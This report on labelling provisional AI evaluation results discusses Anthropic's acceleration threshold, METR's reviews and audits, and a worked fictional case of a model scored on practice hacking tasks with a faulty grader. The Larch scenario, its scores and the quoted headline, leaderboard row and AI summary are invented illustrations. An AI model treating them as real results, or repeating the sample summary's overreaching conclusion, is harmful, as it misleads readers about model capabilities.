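Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. The public August 2026 report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

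Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate of the speed-up there was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

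"Less than two" and "roughly two" differ very little as descriptions of 1.97, but readers would take the first to mean that Anthropic had not reached the threshold and the second to mean that it might have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

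METR's main analysis of Anthropic's progress after October 2025 gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team settled on about two for progress on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Neither a firm "not yet" nor a firm "yes" would have summarized this evidence fairly.

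Later accounts soon dropped the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, kept the range of 1.3 to 3 but labelled it "CI", for confidence interval, although by Brinsa's account the range covered values that would not have surprised the team.

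Anthropic has also disclosed some bad news. In its August report, it admitted that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. In the same document, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In early November, it said in its S-1, the securities filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold, Cotra noted. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

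Anthropic (2025) called its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 an "early pilot", even though the findings were favourable. It gave 20 August 2025 as the cutoff for evidence, about two months before it finalised the report, and said that its safety policy did not yet depend on the conclusions. An evidence cutoff is especially useful because readers can see what the report could not have taken into account.

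In these cases, Anthropic twice gave the public a firmer reassurance than METR thought the evidence supported. That isn't enough to show that Anthropic systematically uses softer labels for alarming results. A better test would compare how often results with each label later changed. If a laboratory's "conclusive" results change as often as its "preliminary" ones, readers can't use the labels to judge which results are more likely to hold up. If its reassuring results change more often than alarming ones with the same label, it has probably applied that label more leniently to the reassuring ones.

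### What could keep publishers honest?

| Safeguard | What it can enforce | What it can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria set in advance | A visible standard that the publisher can't change unnoticed | An honest reading of vague criteria |
| An expiry date | An end to the provisional status, even if the publisher does nothing | The removal of copies already in circulation |
| A regulator separate from the producer | The loss of official approval | A better figure, or a label that the producer doesn't want |
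| An outside audit | A comparison of public claims with private evidence | Publication of evidence that the company wants to keep secret |

Criteria work best when they leave little to interpret. Anthropic's acceleration threshold existed before the August report, so METR and Cotra could challenge the report's conclusion. But the words "observe or expect" and "plausibly" allowed honest disagreement about whether the threshold had been met. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, judged in November that Anthropic had already crossed it. A publisher could reduce such disagreement by saying in advance what it will announce if an estimate is too close to the threshold to tell whether it has been crossed.

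An expiry date prevents publishers from leaving a result "preliminary" for years so that nobody can hold them to it. The rule has to specify what happens when that date passes. MLPerf's rule for previews does, but the UK's rule for statistics in development lets a producer extend its own timetable.

Separating the regulator from the producer gives someone without a stake in the figures a formal say. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation can remove accreditation, though the producer still decides whether to label statistics "in development". AI evaluation has no general equivalent of this regulator. A government institute that tests a model can publish its own result, but that doesn't give it power over how the laboratory labels its result.

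The terms of an outside audit strongly affect what it can achieve, as METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or block its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers still have to take the company's veto into account.

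For the acceleration study, METR had much more access, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers where Anthropic had redacted something important. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

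Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone worried about the speed of AI development, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything embarrassing about its research. METR saw the redacted material and could judge it, but acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and suggested that Congress obtain the full report by subpoena, which has a legal force that no voluntary audit has.

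In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists their other commitments. By the same date, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

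The commitments are voluntary, and none of their deadlines requires the auditors to finish. They cover safety controls rather than the labels on published results, and each company will hire its own auditor. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone checking whether it describes good and bad results in the same way.

An auditor who wanted to check that would need a list of every test the company had run, including unpublished ones. An auditor who saw only the published results could confirm that one Llama variant's score was accurate and never learn about the other 26.

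## What should the label on an AI evaluation result say?

Someone who sees only one sentence about a provisional AI result should still learn that it is provisional, and anyone who wants to know why should be able to find out easily. The label in this section is meant to meet both needs. Its institute, model, test, dates and results are fictional.

A government safety institute tests an early version of a model called Larch, which its developer plans to release in August 2026. The test, LockTest 1.0, has 120 tasks. In each one, Larch has to break into a practice server using a known flaw. The institute runs each task once with a single scaffold, and an automatic grader marks each attempt pass or fail. Larch passes 48 tasks, or 40%. The institute wants to publish on 2 June, before its staff have reviewed the transcripts.

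### What the interval leaves out

The institute first calculates an approximate 95% confidence interval:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 120) ≈ 0.088

The interval therefore runs from 31% to 49%. This formula treats the tasks as independent, which they may not be. Suppose they come in 30 groups of four similar tasks, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the interval widens to 26–54%.

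The choice of formula matters less here. ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. That range isn't centred on 83%, and it matches the Wilson interval, a formula that works better for scores near 0% or 100%. For Larch, the Wilson interval is 32% to 49%.

None of these intervals covers grader mistakes, the effect of a better scaffold, or changes to Larch before release. A more sophisticated analysis wouldn't solve this. The statistical models that NIST tried on 22 AI models and three benchmarks can also estimate how hard each task is, but if the grader counts a crashed server as a break-in, their estimates will include that false success.

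### The headline sentence

The institute puts this sentence at the top of its report:

> An early version of Larch passed 48 of 120 practice hacking tasks on our first, unreviewed scoring.

"Passed" is safer than "solved" because the sentence will still be true if the review finds that some passes were undeserved. The count shows how small the test was, which "40%" alone would not. "Early version" comes before the model's name because people might otherwise apply the score to the model customers can use, as happened with OpenAI's o3. The words "first, unreviewed scoring" are part of the main claim because, in the trial with UK press offices, cautious wording in the main claim survived more often than a separate caveat.

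There is a good case for including the interval too. The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), a guide for UK statisticians, recommends putting any vital message about quality in the key findings. One of its examples is a Department for Transport headline about drink-driving, which estimated that between 220 and 250 people had died, "with a central estimate of 230 deaths".

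The institute leaves the interval out of this first headline because the main doubt is about the scoring. A reader who saw "31% to 49%" might assume the range allowed for scoring mistakes. It would also be wrong to write that Larch "passed 31% to 49% of the tasks", since it passed exactly 48. The interval estimates its pass rate on similar tasks.

### The status line

The next line tells readers what is unsettled, what they shouldn't do with the result, and when they will know more:

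> This result is provisional, and some passes may be scoring errors. It is not suitable for judging the released model or ranking models. We will finish our review by 1 September 2026.

ONS's *Research outputs article template* has a similar warning directly after the main points. Statisticians fill in which method or data source is under review and how this affects quality. The template also advises "caution". The Government Statistical Service considers that word insufficient on its own because readers can't tell from it what they can and can't do with the numbers. The institute replaces "caution" with two specific uses to avoid.

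The status line will probably lower readers' trust in the score, as low evidence ratings did in the experiments by Schneider and colleagues. That is acceptable here because they have good reason to doubt the 40%.

### The one-page declaration

The declaration is for people who need to decide whether the result suits their purpose:

| Entry | What the institute writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether Larch needs a longer hacking test before release |
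| Model | Larch, version of 4 May 2026, which the developer may still change |
| Test | LockTest 1.0: 120 private tasks that our staff wrote in February 2026 |
| Set-up | One scaffold, one run per task, a two-hour limit and the developer's default settings |
| Scoring | Automatic; we have not yet compared it with human judgement |
| Result | 48 of 120 passed (40%); 95% interval 31–49%, if the tasks are independent |
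| Errors outside the interval | Scoring loopholes could lower the score, a better scaffold could raise it, and changes to the model could do either |
| What we can conclude | This version can probably break into some servers that have known flaws |
| What we cannot conclude | How the released model will score, whether it is safe, or whether it is better than another model |
| Comparability | We have not tested any other model with this scaffold |
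| Interests | The developer gave us free access and saw this report a week early, but could not change it |
| Withheld | Task details and working attacks, which we share only with the developer and partner institutes |
| Expected changes | By 1 September we will read all 120 transcripts, and a second team will score them independently; we will then confirm, correct or withdraw the result |

The two entries on conclusions follow the format of a Department for Transport release that the Government Statistical Service uses as an example. Under "What we can conclude", the department reported a statistically significant fall in road casualties. Under "What we cannot conclude", it said the fall in deaths was small enough to be natural variation. With this format, the institute has to apply its general warnings to particular claims.

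The entry on interests mentions the developer's early look because people may wonder whether it influenced the report. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) calls for producers of official statistics to limit access before publication and keep a list of everyone who sees the figures early.

The institute also commits to reading every transcript. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, which is sensible for a large test. But with only 48 passes, a small sample could easily miss the problem. If six of the passes were undeserved and staff read 12 at random, they would have a 16% chance of finding none of the six. Staff should read the failures too, because reviewing the passes alone can only lower the score.

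### The machine-readable fields

The institute also publishes the result as data, for leaderboards and other software:

| Field | Value on 2 June |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 |
| Passes and tasks | 48, 120 |
| 95% interval | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Model version | Larch, 4 May 2026 |
| Test and grader versions | LockTest 1.0, grader 1.0 |
| Result status | Provisional |
| Grader status | Unreviewed |
| Review due | 1 September 2026 |
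| Replaces | None |
| Replaced by | None |

The result and the grader have separate status fields because either can be settled without the other, and a single code can hide which one is unsettled. For example, FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, defines a "preliminary" result as one whose data "may be incomplete or unverified", so a doctor can't tell from the code which problem applies.

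FHIR's code "amended" applies only to results that change after they are final. If the institute used FHIR's codes and corrected Larch's score during the review, the score would be "preliminary" both before and after, and the correction wouldn't show. The fields "replaces" and "replaced by" make the correction visible. They also correspond to the links that Batzner and colleagues propose for corrected records in Every Eval Ever.

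Every Eval Ever doesn't allow new fields at the top level of a record, so the institute would have to put its status fields under additional details. Software should treat an empty status field as "unknown", even though SDMX allows software to treat it as "normal".

### Correcting the score

On 1 July a staff member notices that Larch crashed a server and the grader counted it as a pass. The institute doesn't yet know how many other passes are wrong. DSIT's policy for this situation is to add a note that the figures may change, so the institute writes above the score: "We have found a scoring error. The score is likely to fall."

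By 14 July staff have read all 120 transcripts. They have found six undeserved passes and no undeserved failures, which leaves 42 successes out of 120, or 35%. The institute publishes this notice:

> **Correction, 14 July 2026.** The early version of Larch solved 42 of 120 LockTest tasks (35%), not 48 (40%). On six tasks it crashed the server instead of breaking in, and our grader wrongly counted these as passes. We have fixed the grader. The model's answers and the tasks have not changed. Anyone who has used the 40% figure should replace it with 35%. The original result is still available below.

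The Government Statistical Service wants publishers to explain why they made a correction and what effect it has. It gives the example of Sport England, whose software had misclassified people who did exactly 150 minutes of physical activity. Sport England explained that it had slightly under-reported the number of active people as a result, and that the problem didn't affect the quality of the data it had collected. The institute also states in its notice what hasn't changed, so that readers don't think Larch got worse between June and July.

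The institute keeps both versions on the page:

| Version | Published | Score | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 June 2026 | 48 of 120 (40%) | 31–49% | Replaced: six undeserved passes |
| 2 | 14 July 2026 | 42 of 120 (35%) | 26–44% | Provisional until the second team has scored the transcripts |

DSIT, by contrast, removes the old edition of a spreadsheet when it replaces it, and supplies the old edition on request. It marks revised columns with "[r]", but only in the first edition after the change. This approach suits a series with regular new editions. An AI score may never have another edition, and someone who finds "40%" in an old slide needs to see immediately what happened to that score. The institute therefore keeps the old score and the reason for the change public.

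Now that staff have checked the scoring, the institute can include the interval in its headline sentence:

> An early version of Larch solved 42 of 120 practice hacking tasks (35%), and we estimate that it would solve 26% to 44% of similar tasks.

### Why the error was not chance

It would be misleading for the institute to say that the change was within the margin of error, even though the corrected score of 35% lies inside the original interval of 31% to 49%. That interval showed how much the score might vary if the institute used other tasks of the same kind with the same grader. The grader would have counted crashed servers as passes on those tasks too.

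On a larger test of 1,200 tasks with the same share of crashes, the score would still be 40%, but the interval would shrink to 37–43% and no longer contain 35%.

The five-point change also has no sampling error, because both scores come from the same 120 attempts. Staff can name the six tasks that account for it. An error of this size is realistic. Hamin and Edelman reported that crashed servers inflated scores on CAISI's internal hacking benchmark by a similar amount.

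Attributing the error to chance would also leave the institute with no reason to fix its grader. If it has used the same grader on other models, it needs to rescore them all.

### What survives when people copy the result

These three texts show how people might repeat the original result of 2 June. They are invented as well, so they show how the label could fail, but not how often.

- **News headline:** "AI model passes 40% of hacking tests, safety institute finds"
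- **Leaderboard row:** "Larch, LockTest 1.0, 40.0, P"
- **AI summary:** "An early version of the AI model Larch passed 48 of 120 practice hacking tasks, according to provisional results from a government safety institute. This suggests that Larch will pose a serious cybersecurity risk when it is released."

| Information in the label | Headline | Leaderboard row | AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Lost | Lost | Kept |
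| Early version of the model | Lost | Lost | Kept, then ignored |
| Provisional status | Lost | Kept as "P" | Kept |
| Possible scoring errors | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| 95% interval | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Uses to avoid | Lost | Lost | Lost, and the second sentence is one of them |
| Review date | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The AI summary may do the most harm, even though it keeps the most information. Its first sentence is accurate, but its second is a conclusion about the released model, which the institute had told readers not to draw. Scoring summaries by how many caveats they keep would therefore overrate this one.

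The institute can fix some of these problems. The journalist had to cut a long sentence down to a headline, so the press release could offer a short one, such as "Early AI model passes 48 of 120 hacking tests in unreviewed score". The Government Statistical Service similarly advises statisticians to write explanations that the press can easily reuse, and to have a sign-off process for press releases.

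The institute could register the model on the leaderboard as "Larch (4 May test version)", since people usually keep the name when they copy a result. It has less control over AI summaries, but it can put the warning about the released model in the same paragraph as the score wherever that score appears.

After the correction, a leaderboard that follows the "replaced by" link can update its row automatically, but the headline will stay at 40% unless someone contacts the news outlet. The UK Statistics Authority expects producers to monitor how people use their statistics and to challenge notable misuse. A reasonable minimum for the institute would be to search for the old figure after a correction and write to whoever runs the most widely read pages that still use it.

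### Who may remove the label?

Other publishers can use the same four layers, but they need different wording and different rules for removing the word "provisional".

| Publisher | Who may remove "provisional" | Evidence needed | If the review date passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, in a system card | A named senior scientist outside the teams that build and sell the model | A test of the released version and a human check of the scoring; for a reassuring result, confirmation by an outside evaluator | The card shows "review overdue" |
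| Safety institute, in a report | Its head of measurement, but never the developer | A review of every transcript and a matching score from a second team | The institute explains the delay and sets a new date |
| Public leaderboard | The maintainers, but never the company that submitted the score | Full settings, transcripts and the maintainers' own run on the public version | The score leaves the ranking but stays in the archive |

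A system card is the document a laboratory publishes about a model at release. Readers will assume that its scores describe the released model. If the developer of Larch reported its own test of the May version in a system card, it should write: "We tested a version from 4 May. The released model may score higher or lower. We will publish its score by 1 September." It should also say how many versions it tested and why it reported this one.

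A laboratory benefits from removing the label from a reassuring result quickly, so the team selling the model shouldn't decide when to remove it. The UK Statistics Authority has a comparable rule that requires producers of official statistics to get approval from their chief statistician or head of profession before they publish statistics in development or make a major revision. That person still works for the producer, so a laboratory should also need outside confirmation before it calls a reassuring result settled.

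The safety institute can use the label as written. To decide when to remove the label, the institute can adapt the factors ONS considers for statistics in development, which include whether the methods are robust, whether coverage is good, whether users find the figures useful and credible, and whether the planned development phase has ended. The end of that phase is a reason to make a decision, but it isn't evidence that the result is sound. If the second team hasn't finished by 1 September, the word "provisional" should stay.

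The result has the same limits after the institute removes the word "provisional". Once the second team agrees on 42 successes, the score of 35% is settled, but it still describes an early version of Larch with one scaffold. The institute should keep both facts next to the score permanently, because readers could otherwise take the missing label to mean that the score now applies to the released model. It should also explain why it now has confidence in the result, as OSR expects of statistics producers.

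A leaderboard has room for only a few words, so it should replace the code "P" with "Provisional until 1 Sept" and link to the declaration. If that date passes without the required evidence, the maintainers should remove the score from the ranking but not delete it. NHSBSA's *Dataset Lifecycle Statuses and Statistical Types*, a guide to one part of the UK health service's open data, similarly marks datasets that are no longer maintained as "retired" and keeps them available for reference and audit.

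### Evidence for each choice

| Choice | Main basis | How far it supports the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Caution within the headline sentence | Experiment | It survived more often in health news, but that comparison was not randomised |
| An estimate followed by an interval | Experiments | This cost little trust, but nobody showed that it improves decisions |
| A warning about weak scoring, despite the loss of trust | Experiments | People tend to trust unrated evidence more than evidence rated low |
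| A status line directly under the main result | Agency practice | ONS's template uses this position |
| A review date and criteria set in advance | Agency practice | UK statistics producers must publish both, but can extend the date |
| A correction notice with the cause and effect | Agency practice | UK guidance requires both |
| An old version that stays public | Agency practice | Eurostat publishes vintages, but DSIT removes old editions |
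| "48 of 120 passed" instead of "40%" | Judgement | Journalists may calculate the percentage anyway |
| Named uses to avoid | Judgement | MLCommons did this for an early benchmark, apparently without testing the effect |
| Separate status fields for the result and the grader | Judgement | Existing codes often combine the two |
| Rules for removing the label at laboratories and leaderboards | Judgement | They adapt UK and MLPerf rules to publishers with different incentives |

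The Government Statistical Service advises statisticians to use words like "estimates" throughout a publication to indicate uncertainty, but such words made no difference in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. The institute can still call its score an estimate where that is accurate, but it shouldn't rely on the word to warn readers that the score is uncertain.
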